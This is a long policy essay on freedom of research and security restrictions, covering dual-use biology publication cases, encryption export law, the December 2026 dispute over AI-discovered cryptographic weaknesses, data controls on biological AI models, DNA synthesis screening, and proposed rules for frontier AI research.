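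Under this reading, the exemption for basic research covers very little. Most experiments in biology change something to see what happens, so nearly all of them have a practical aim in the court's sense. Kawaoka's research was much like Fouchier's, but he worked mainly in Wisconsin, where the exemption depends on whether scientists intend to publish. American officials did not demand a licence from him.

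An appeals court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside in July 2015 without deciding whether the manuscript had needed a licence. The court held that the scientists no longer had a legal interest in the answer because they had received a licence. This is a common problem with challenges to licensing, because a government can avoid a ruling on its powers by granting the licence. The next scientist then has to apply without knowing whether the law requires it. EU export law has since changed, but it still exempts basic scientific research on much the same terms.

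### A toxin with no known antitoxin

At about the same time, scientists at California's health department withheld a hazardous detail without a lawsuit. They had found a seemingly new botulinum toxin in bacteria from a baby with botulism. They consulted government agencies before publishing in 2013 and, with the journal's agreement, kept back the toxin's sequence until others found that an existing antitoxin worked.

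The toxin paper left out one specific detail, but readers could still learn that the toxin existed, and everybody knew what had to happen before the detail could be published. The bird flu request had no such end point, because nobody could say when a method for making flu more contagious would become safe to publish.

But this secrecy made the sequence and samples hard to obtain, so at first few laboratories could check the claim that no antitoxin worked. The claim turned out to be wrong. When authors withhold a detail for safety, they should let at least a few independent laboratories test whether the danger is real.

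### When code is speech

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed an arms export licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for the program and, at first, for the paper too. He sued, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The ruling stopped counting as precedent when the court agreed to rehear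 the case with a larger panel, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, who taught computer law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government allowed him to export a printed chapter containing code, but not the same code in electronic form. In 2000 a different appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it thought the government could have more reason to regulate code than ordinary text, because code can control a computer. It therefore chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

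The law on code is less favourable to researchers than people often assume, since one of the rulings has no force and the other left the main question open. Both still favour a mathematician who has found a weakness in an encryption method and wants to explain it in a paper. Like code, a proof is expressive, but it performs no function until somebody turns it into a program.

### The dispute of December 2026

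Cryptographers learn whether a code is secure by trying to break it, and AI has become very good at this. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also described a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in operation, and Anthropic published both.

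Later findings were more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the US government. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect the official US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

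The statement did not mention a pause in research, and reports conflict on whether there was one. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said that it was not slowing AI.

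Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography research, the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit what customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reported that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research, and that the NSA's legal authority was unclear.

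If the companies were free to refuse, the request to pause was no more a prior restraint than the request to the bird flu journals was. But the government has a lot of influence over AI companies. VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models, in what resembled a secret regulatory regime. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private parties not to support someone's speech but may not coerce them, for instance by threatening to use their regulatory powers. A company that believed the release of its next model depended on its answer could reasonably see the NSA's request as a threat.

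But the companies may never complain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive research should happen and who should see it. An academic who loses access to a model would find it hard to sue instead. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), social media users claimed that officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that the government, rather than the platforms, was responsible. Like the platforms, AI companies have their own reasons for imposing restrictions, in this case on code-breaking.

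Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made the best-known argument against a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomed coordination with security agencies and thought researchers should be careful about when they disclose weaknesses in systems people use. But she opposed slowing discovery itself, arguing that people trust a code because it has survived many attempts to break it, so research that finds weaknesses makes cryptography stronger. She also doubted that anyone could keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but other experts made similar points. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Castro (2026),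 in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warned that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave the public, businesses and the government more exposed.

Goldwasser's distinction is good but doesn't fully answer the government's concern. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' research. If a company's security is poor, making a discovery can help an adversary even if nobody publishes it. A short pause while the company improves its security could therefore be reasonable, but a long one is harder to defend. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, a few more weeks could use up most of the lead the pause was meant to protect.

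The argument for keeping the details of the known weaknesses secret is much stronger, and resembles the one in the botulinum case. Organisations can defend themselves by switching to post-quantum encryption, and the secrecy can end when enough of them have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, although banks and hospitals may take far longer. However, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, and that people online responded to the lack of detail with rumours that major codes were already broken.

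The proposed clearance rule would be the hardest to justify. It would apply before the research had produced any results, and it would cover theoretical work, which governments have rarely restricted in this way. If it had no deadlines and no right of appeal, it would have the same faults as the licensing system in Bernstein's case. It would also exclude people by nationality, since US security clearances normally go only to citizens. One Reuters source said that some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work.

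### Screening researchers

Controls on sharing knowledge can easily become controls on who may take part in research. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in an American laboratory counts as an export to that person's country. The exemption for fundamental research therefore protects foreign students' participation as well as publication. If a university accepts limits on what it may publish, it can lose the exemption and may have to keep some foreign students out of the laboratory.

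Some of the threats that research security is meant to counter are real. *A Duty to Protect from Science?* describes Robert Mo, a Chinese national who was sentenced to three years in prison in the United States in 2016 for his part in a plot to steal corn seeds from fields in Iowa. The seeds had commercial value but could not be used to start an epidemic. Policies on research security often treat commercial secrets and dangerous knowledge as one problem, although protecting a company's profits is a much weaker reason to limit a scientist's freedom than preventing mass death.

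The Council of the EU adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. Kunz discussed the proposal for it in Verfassungsblog. The recommendation identifies AI, biotechnology, advanced semiconductors and quantum technology as especially critical. Its guiding principle is that research should be "as open as possible, and as closed as necessary". The Council recommends that governments set up advisory centres, enforce export controls and look for risks from any country. It also recommends that funders examine risky projects before paying for them, and that universities separate sensitive laboratories and data from the rest.

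The Netherlands has proposed a stricter measure, a bill that would create a legal basis for screening researchers and master's students who want to work with "sensitive knowledge". It had not become law when Kunz wrote about it in October 2025. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences believes the bill would limit academic freedom, and ten research institutions warned that it would worsen the country's research climate. Kunz thinks such screening affects both the freedom of individual scientists and the autonomy of universities.

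The United States has gone further in restricting the research it funds. Under the July 2026 policy, federal agencies may not fund life-science research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern. The government had until 17 November 2026 to draw up its list, which it must review every year. The presidential order behind the policy gave China as an example of such a country. The rule applies to any life-science topic, including wheat as well as bird flu. It does not cover people who work inside the United States.

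### Nationality, affiliation and topic

A ban on research into a topic treats all scientists alike. If a government forbids work on a certain virus, Dutch and Iranian scientists lose the same freedom, and both can study another virus. A rule that excludes Iranians, by contrast, applies to people who have done nothing wrong and can't easily change their nationality. It also marks all of them as suspects to their colleagues.

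After the UN imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, the Dutch government barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and some specialised university courses. A group of Iranian nationals, some of them also Dutch citizens, challenged the ban in court. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that it was unlawful discrimination because the state had not adequately justified singling out one nationality. The government wanted to keep nuclear knowledge from Iran, but a person of any nationality could have passed it on.

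Nationality is relevant to espionage because a government can order its citizens to help its intelligence services, and can threaten their families at home if they refuse. But it is a very poor predictor of what any one person will do. Suppose 2,000 students from a hostile country apply for sensitive courses, and two of them are working for its intelligence service. Banning the whole group would stop those two but also exclude 1,998 innocent people, and it would miss any local student the same service had paid.

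*A Duty to Protect from Science?* argues that research security is compatible with the human right to science as long as governments do not apply it arbitrarily or discriminate. Its example of a policy that failed this test is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to prosecutions of several academics of Chinese origin. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an American citizen, of hiding his links to China, then dropped the charges a year later. His case suggests that suspicion of foreign nationals tends to extend to citizens who share their ethnicity, which is even harder to defend.

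Affiliation is usually better evidence than nationality. People choose their employers, and someone who works for a military laboratory may have to share what they learn. But if nearly all of a university's students come from one country, a rule against everyone who has ever studied there can work much like a ban on a nationality. Such a rule also punishes people for a choice they may have made at eighteen, before the university was on any list.

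Courts offer uneven protection against such rules. The European Court of Human Rights requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently solely because of their nationality. American courts give the federal government much more freedom in dealing with foreigners, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The American colleagues of foreign researchers may not have much more protection. In Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), US professors argued that they had a right to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court accepted that the First Amendment was involved but held that the government needed only a legitimate, good-faith reason to exclude him.

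A fairer system would limit screening to a short list of dangerous topics and apply it to everyone who wants access to them, regardless of nationality. Officials would assess each person's actual links and conduct, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. This would cost more than relying on a list of countries and would still miss some spies.

The best justification for the US funding ban is that American officials can't properly inspect a laboratory in a hostile country. That is a good reason to withhold money for dangerous research, but the policy already has a separate rule for countries with inadequate oversight, which requires an agency to assess the risk and the institution before deciding. For listed countries of concern, the ban applies without that assessment, even to a wheat study that nobody thinks is dangerous.

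## Limits on biological data and AI models for biology

A biology model learns from its training data, so whoever controls the data can limit the model's abilities without forbidding any experiment. Nobody can write down the rules that connect a virus's genome with how it spreads or how sick it makes people, so models have to find those patterns in measurements. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that models will probably keep needing large datasets.

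A model trained without data on the viruses that threaten people should be bad at designing them but still useful for studying crops or cancer. The data are also harder to produce than a model is to copy, because measuring how a change to a virus alters its behaviour takes trained people and an expensive laboratory, while anyone can download an open-weight model. Developers have set most of the limits so far, since US policy on dangerous research leaves nearly all purely computational work unrestricted.

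### Leaving viruses out

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announced that the team was sharing the model's weights, code and training data. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for its open version. Both models did worse on tasks involving viruses as a result of these exclusions.

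Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured the effect more carefully. The team, which included researchers from AISI and Oxford, trained a protein model at five sizes, with and without viral proteins. When trained with viral proteins, the largest model was much better than the smallest at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. When trained without them, the gain from smallest to largest was only 36% as big (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the gain was 99% as big as it was for the models trained with viral proteins. Across the study's tests, leaving out viral proteins kept performance on non-viral proteins about the same or improved it slightly.

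Excluding data on viruses barely affects the rest of biology, but it hinders people who study viruses. It is hard to prevent misuse without hindering their research, because vaccine designers also need to predict what mutations will do. Chan and colleagues report that during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

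The protection is also uneven, since most of the drop in average performance on the mutation test came from a single family of viruses. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how much a lower score reduces the risk of an epidemic.

The protection from excluding data also does not last. Maiwald and colleagues found that someone with the missing data and a modest budget could restore the lost performance. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had undone the exclusion and put the altered model online. Researchers later tested how much ability they could recover and got what Chan and colleagues call a modest result, but that may not hold for larger models or better data.

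Maiwald and colleagues concluded that excluding data is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. One of their results was encouraging for data controls. When they removed only some viruses, the model mostly got worse at those viruses and not at others, which suggests it could not easily make up for missing data by learning from related material. A narrow restriction might therefore work without making a model much less useful for virology in general.

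### A board for new pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a law to control a small class of pathogen data before AI developers can obtain it. The law would cover only data that scientists have not yet created. The paper sorts biological data into five levels by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
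|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive or avoid detection | Users must also prove their identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
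| 4 | What makes possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

In a secure computing environment, researchers send their program to the data instead of downloading the data. The program runs there, and only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way, though not to train large AI models.

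If a team planned to measure how well antibodies from vaccinated people block different strains of a dangerous flu virus, the lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple online tool. A committee at the university or in the region would check the classification by a fixed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Other scientists who wanted to use the measurements would apply for access and get a decision within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a neutral body. If the virus went on to cause a major outbreak, policymakers would lift the restrictions on its data.

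Bloomfield and colleagues reject self-regulation because of how it has worked in the United States. Like Evans and colleagues, they object that NIH oversees research it also funds. They add that NIH has delegated much of this oversight to committees at the institutions that do the research. They accept that this protects academic autonomy, but think it leaves too much authority with people who aren't objective enough about the risks. The rules also tend to bind only those who take government money. Without common rules, each developer has to guess which data are risky. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on this.

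The proposal also sets deadlines for officials' decisions and allows appeals. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer requests, and scientists have complained that some refusals seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research. The deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent such delays and refusals. They would also avoid two of the faults that the appeals court found in the encryption licensing system that Daniel Bernstein challenged.

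The proposal builds on a broader call from scientists. In February 2025 a conference marked fifty years since the Asilomar meeting, which led to the first US safety guidelines for genetic engineering. Participants later published 27 "entreaties". In the one on AI, they suggested graded "data access levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and warned that these would not be enough without other measures, such as checks on users. Bromberg concedes in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* that many of the suggested safeguards did not yet exist or had not been adequately tested.

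More than 100 researchers had endorsed the entreaty, as the abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) makes clear, but Axios reported that they had endorsed the data framework itself. The *Science* article expanded the entreaty's general call into a proposal to restrict a narrow set of data. Michael Imperiale, one of its authors, had concluded in 2015 that the dual-use label was failing to identify the research that needed scrutiny. A list of specific data types is a reasonable answer to that complaint.

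The evidence for the proposal doesn't quite match the data that the proposal would control. Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of removing viral protein sequences, and most of the relevant data of that kind are already public. The strictest levels would mainly cover new measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements matter most, because it is hard to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. They admit that some models already do fairly well with sequences only, and that the levels would need revision if this became common. The case for the top levels will remain a plausible guess until somebody compares models trained with and without the measurements.

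Some of the proposed security measures also seem excessive. At level 3, the system would monitor how each user types and moves the cursor, and at level 4 it would add facial recognition. The system might also plant false records to catch thieves. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that honest researchers could use these records by accident, so the measure could damage science.

### Managed access to the models

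Developers can also restrict access to the model. Managed access means giving data or a model only to approved users, or only through a supervised service. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, set out a version for biology in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Harmless tools would stay open, and developers would check users more thoroughly for riskier tools. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the other main principle is to balance security against fair access for legitimate researchers.

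Deciding who is a legitimate user is difficult. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that developers rely on research institutions, which already vet the people they hire and review their experiments. This would take most professors little time or money. The argument is that a design is of little practical use without laboratory testing, which usually requires an institution anyway. But an independent researcher may want a model only to analyse data. The UN committee thinks the right to research should protect amateurs, which is hard to reconcile with requiring an employer to vouch for every user.

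Some organisations are adopting managed access voluntarily. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to grade access to its pandemic-preparedness platform by the risk of each dataset and tool. Its users would include public health officials and vaccine manufacturers as well as researchers. Yassif, of NTI, writes that the organisation will next define clear risk levels and work with partners to show how managed access can work in practice.

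Developers cannot manage access to a tool if they release its weights, and managed access will protect less if coding agents learn to rebuild unreleased tools. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that controlling data could avoid the need to restrict models. If few people can get the data that would make an open model dangerous, developers have less reason to keep the model closed. This could leave scientists better off overall, since far more of them use models than produce the most hazardous data.

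### What openness gives

Science depends on people checking one another's work. If a laboratory reports that its model predicts which flu strains will evade a vaccine, others need the model and at least some of the data to test whether the claim holds for other strains. A secure computing environment allows some checking, but researchers have to apply for access and may get only summary results. Secrecy can also hide dangers. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model trained on proprietary or state-controlled data might be able to do.

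Paperwork would burden small laboratories most. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure platform, with users' fees covering part of its running costs. A large American university could easily pay the fee, but a public health laboratory in a poor country might struggle to, and it might also lack a committee that the platform's managers would trust. Governments are already negotiating over access to genomic data and a fair share of the benefits, at the World Health Organization and under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Countries that send in virus samples are unlikely to welcome needing a foreign board's permission to use the results.

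Wellcome, a British research foundation, says that more open approaches can speed up discovery but may also reinforce inequality. Free data are most useful to people with large computers. An openly released model helps poorer laboratories more directly, because they can use it without paying to train one.

The case for openness is strongest for vaccines. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions in a serious outbreak, which is sensible, but scientists build and test their methods between outbreaks. A team that couldn't practise on good data beforehand would be slower once the restrictions ended. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, similarly criticise policies that focus only on risk. They want governments to promote the benefits too, for instance by investing in public priorities. A data board could do some of this by treating a delay to vaccine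 research as a harm it has to report.

None of this justifies putting every dataset on the open web. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that data should not be available "where no one can track who downloads it". That seems right for the few measurements that would help most to make a virus deadlier, but it is a weak argument for restricting level 1, which includes ordinary viral sequences that many laboratories use every week.

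### From a pledge to a purchasing rule

In 2024 a group of protein designers published a set of commitments that focused on synthetic DNA, because no design can do harm until somebody makes it. The commitments had 131 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, when The Decoder reported on them. The signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous orders, to do research only for the benefit of society, and to keep evaluating the risks of their software. They generally supported open access to AI tools, but accepted that some systems might need restrictions if they posed unresolved risks.

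A pledge binds only the people who sign it, and nobody planning an attack would sign. Since the pledge was made, its part about DNA has gained the most political support. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). According to Nextgov, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

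In screening, a supplier compares each DNA order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is, before making the DNA. If something looks wrong, a person investigates. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice back to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus and private organisations began looking for ways to prevent misuse. For years, American suppliers screened orders voluntarily.

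On 5 November 2026, the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job the software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The penalties resemble those in the July policy on dangerous research. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

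*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions that *Science* collected. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, though he found some of the wording too loose. Gigi Gronvall was more reserved, pointing out that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves older benchtop machines in use and doesn't address ways of altering organisms without synthetic DNA.

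The largest gap is that private buyers are exempt. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that firms that screen carefully have had to compete with firms that don't screen. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address screening, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to a brief by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers.

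AI may make screening harder because, as Chan and colleagues warn, software that looks for similarity to known threats can miss a new sequence with the same function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins, without impairing their function, to give suppliers more information about where a design came from. The mark can help only if the designer's software adds it.

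Screening also has to stay cheap and quick to preserve scientific freedom. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) list this among their goals for 2030, along with screening by more than 80% of suppliers. They also want enough secrecy that a criminal can't tell which supplier might let an order through. Keeping the software's details secret is reasonable, but a scientist whose order is refused still needs a reason and someone to complain to.

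### Whether screening is enough

These measures restrict different freedoms. When developers leave viruses out of a model's training data, no government has interfered with anyone, and other scientists have no right to a model trained on them. A law requiring developers to leave viruses out would limit their freedom of inquiry. A law that put a model under managed access would limit the developers' freedom to publish it and everyone else's freedom to use it.

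Data controls mostly affect publication and the use of other people's results. The virologist in the antibody example could still do her experiment, but she couldn't post her measurements online. In the United States, such a law would restrict speech because of its content, and a court might well treat it as a prior restraint because she would need a decision before publishing. The checks on what leaves a secure computing environment raise the same problem, especially if a reviewer can hold back results a paper depends on. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest NIH could write the rules itself if Congress is slow. Grant conditions are usually easier to defend, though the Stanford ruling on artificial-heart research suggests a court could still object.

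Screening leaves people free to read, compute and publish. It limits inquiry only when a scientist needs a physical molecule, and it applies regardless of what she hopes to learn, so it is much closer to a containment rule than to censorship. Suppliers may still be suspicious of an amateur with no institution, and some people will hesitate to place an innocent order if a mistake could bring a call from the FBI. These burdens are small compared with losing the right to publish a finding.

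Under Article 52 and under strict scrutiny, a government has to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Screening is milder, and a court would consider it even if the government had never tried it. Screening may not work as well, since it does not currently stop everything, but some of the gaps exist only because legislators have not closed them. A government that restricts scientists' data because private buyers can avoid screening should first require screening for private buyers.

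Even the best possible law would leave other gaps. A hostile state can make its own DNA, some alterations don't need a supplier, and software will sometimes fail to recognise a new design. These gaps are reasons for a second safeguard on the data that would help an attacker most. They could justify restricting level 4, and perhaps part of level 3, if tests showed that such data make models more dangerous. For levels 1 and 2, where the data are mostly useful for ordinary research and the danger is less direct, universal screening looks like the less restrictive means that the law requires.

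## Limits on research into AI itself

A biology model cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes the DNA it has designed, so governments can still intervene at that point. A frontier model that writes software and acts on computer networks can cause harm without any such step. If it is already dangerous while running inside the company that trained it, a rule about release comes too late, and a government that wants to prevent the harm has to restrict the research. How much justification that restriction requires depends partly on whether the work counts as science.

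### An experiment that makes a product

Before training a frontier model, a company's researchers run many small experiments to compare designs and data mixtures. They use the results to predict how a much larger model will perform, then test the prediction in the main training run, which is very expensive. They can't know in advance everything the model will be able to do. After the main run, the company trains the model further to make it useful and safe, tests it and sells access to it.

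The small experiments are plainly research. The main run is harder to classify because it is used both to answer the researchers' question and to make the product the company sells. The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, which governments use to decide what to count as research spending, includes the "experimental development" of new products if the work is novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic and possible for others to reproduce or use. A frontier training run would probably qualify, but a routine update to a finished chatbot would not.

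The German courts' definition of research is similar to the one written for statisticians, and the courts' definition can cover work in private firms. The statistical definition does not itself determine what a constitution protects.

Asking what a particular rule restricts makes more sense than classifying AI development as a whole. A law that makes developers buy insurance before they sell a model regulates a product, but a ban on training models beyond a certain size also limits how far people may investigate, so the government should have to defend it as a limit on science. American judges might not demand that, since they could treat training as conduct and ask only for a rational basis.

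Suppose a university team trains a small model to find out why larger ones sometimes deceive their users, and publishes the paper, code and weights. The team chose the question, anyone can check the answer, and voters might want to know it. The arguments for freedom of research based on benefit, discovery, democracy and autonomy all support the team, and a small model poses little danger.

If a company secretly trains a frontier model and uses it to design the next one, its researchers still have some claim to freedom of science, but outsiders can't learn from the work or judge how dangerous it is. That is a good reason to allow inspections, which leave the researchers free to continue. The researchers' claim also weakens as the company hands more of the work to machines, because there is less human inquiry to protect. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, September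 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, AI now "leads" more than a quarter of the company's research and development.

A company that trains a model in secret has a weak claim to freedom of science. Its claim is much stronger if it publishes the weights, because thousands of other researchers can then study them. But a secret training run can be stopped at any time, whereas published weights can't be withdrawn if the model turns out to be dangerous.

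### Where the European exemption ends

The EU AI Act of 2024 has two exemptions for research, and its preamble gives respect for freedom of science as one reason for them. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Neither depends on who employs the researchers, so companies can use both. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal for those amendments did not change either exemption.

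The word "sole" makes the first exemption fairly narrow. A hospital that builds a model only to study how tumours grow is exempt, but it loses the exemption if its doctors start using the model to choose treatments. A general chatbot doesn't become exempt when a scientist uses it in an experiment, because nobody developed it only for research.

The second exemption ends when the developer puts the model on the market or into service. It also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as tests on actual job applicants. Giving a model away can count as putting it on the market if the developer does so in the course of a commercial activity, so a company can't avoid the Act by charging nothing. A university that posts the weights of a small research model has a better argument that it isn't engaged in commerce, though having a corporate partner might weaken that argument.

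Supervision of the largest models starts before the exemption ends. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to train such a model, but must notify it within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training is finished. A developer that sells such a model must also assess and reduce the risks from its development and use.

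The Act does much less to restrict a model that never reaches the market, so the most secretive frontier research may be the least regulated. If a company trains a frontier model only to help design its successor, most of the duties on general-purpose models may never apply. The company could also claim the first exemption by arguing that it uses the model solely for research and development. The Commission could reply that the exemption exists to protect science, not product development. The requirement that the research be "scientific" gives that reply some support, but the company would still have a decent case.

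### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws.

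| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | The government may block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval first | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it |
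| Effect on research inside a company | The July version let the government suspend development | Mostly indirect | Tests before internal use, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would mainly restrict the release of AI models. A company could train and study any model, but would need approval before anyone else could use it. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill would still affect research, because a company that can't sell a model has less money for the next one, and outside scientists can't study a model that the regulator has refused to approve.

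Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, but it may restrict research more directly. The July 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*) describes its purpose as federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, explained that the government could suspend either. If the revised bill keeps that power, an official could stop a training run as well as a launch. The July version would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision replaced this approach with a federal minimum and added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

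The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would restrict inquiry most directly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a set of safety rules with civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft text goes beyond safety checks by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

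These two powers deserve different treatment. A rule that a human must supervise experiments governs how people do research but leaves them free to ask any question. It is close to a containment rule, and it most affects research that machines do by themselves, which has the weakest claim to protection. A limit on the growth of capabilities caps how much researchers may achieve. It is easier to defend than censorship, because the government would want it even if the company promised never to publish anything. But it still stops people from finding out what a more capable model would be like. A court applying Article 52 to such a limit would ask why inspections and human oversight weren't enough.

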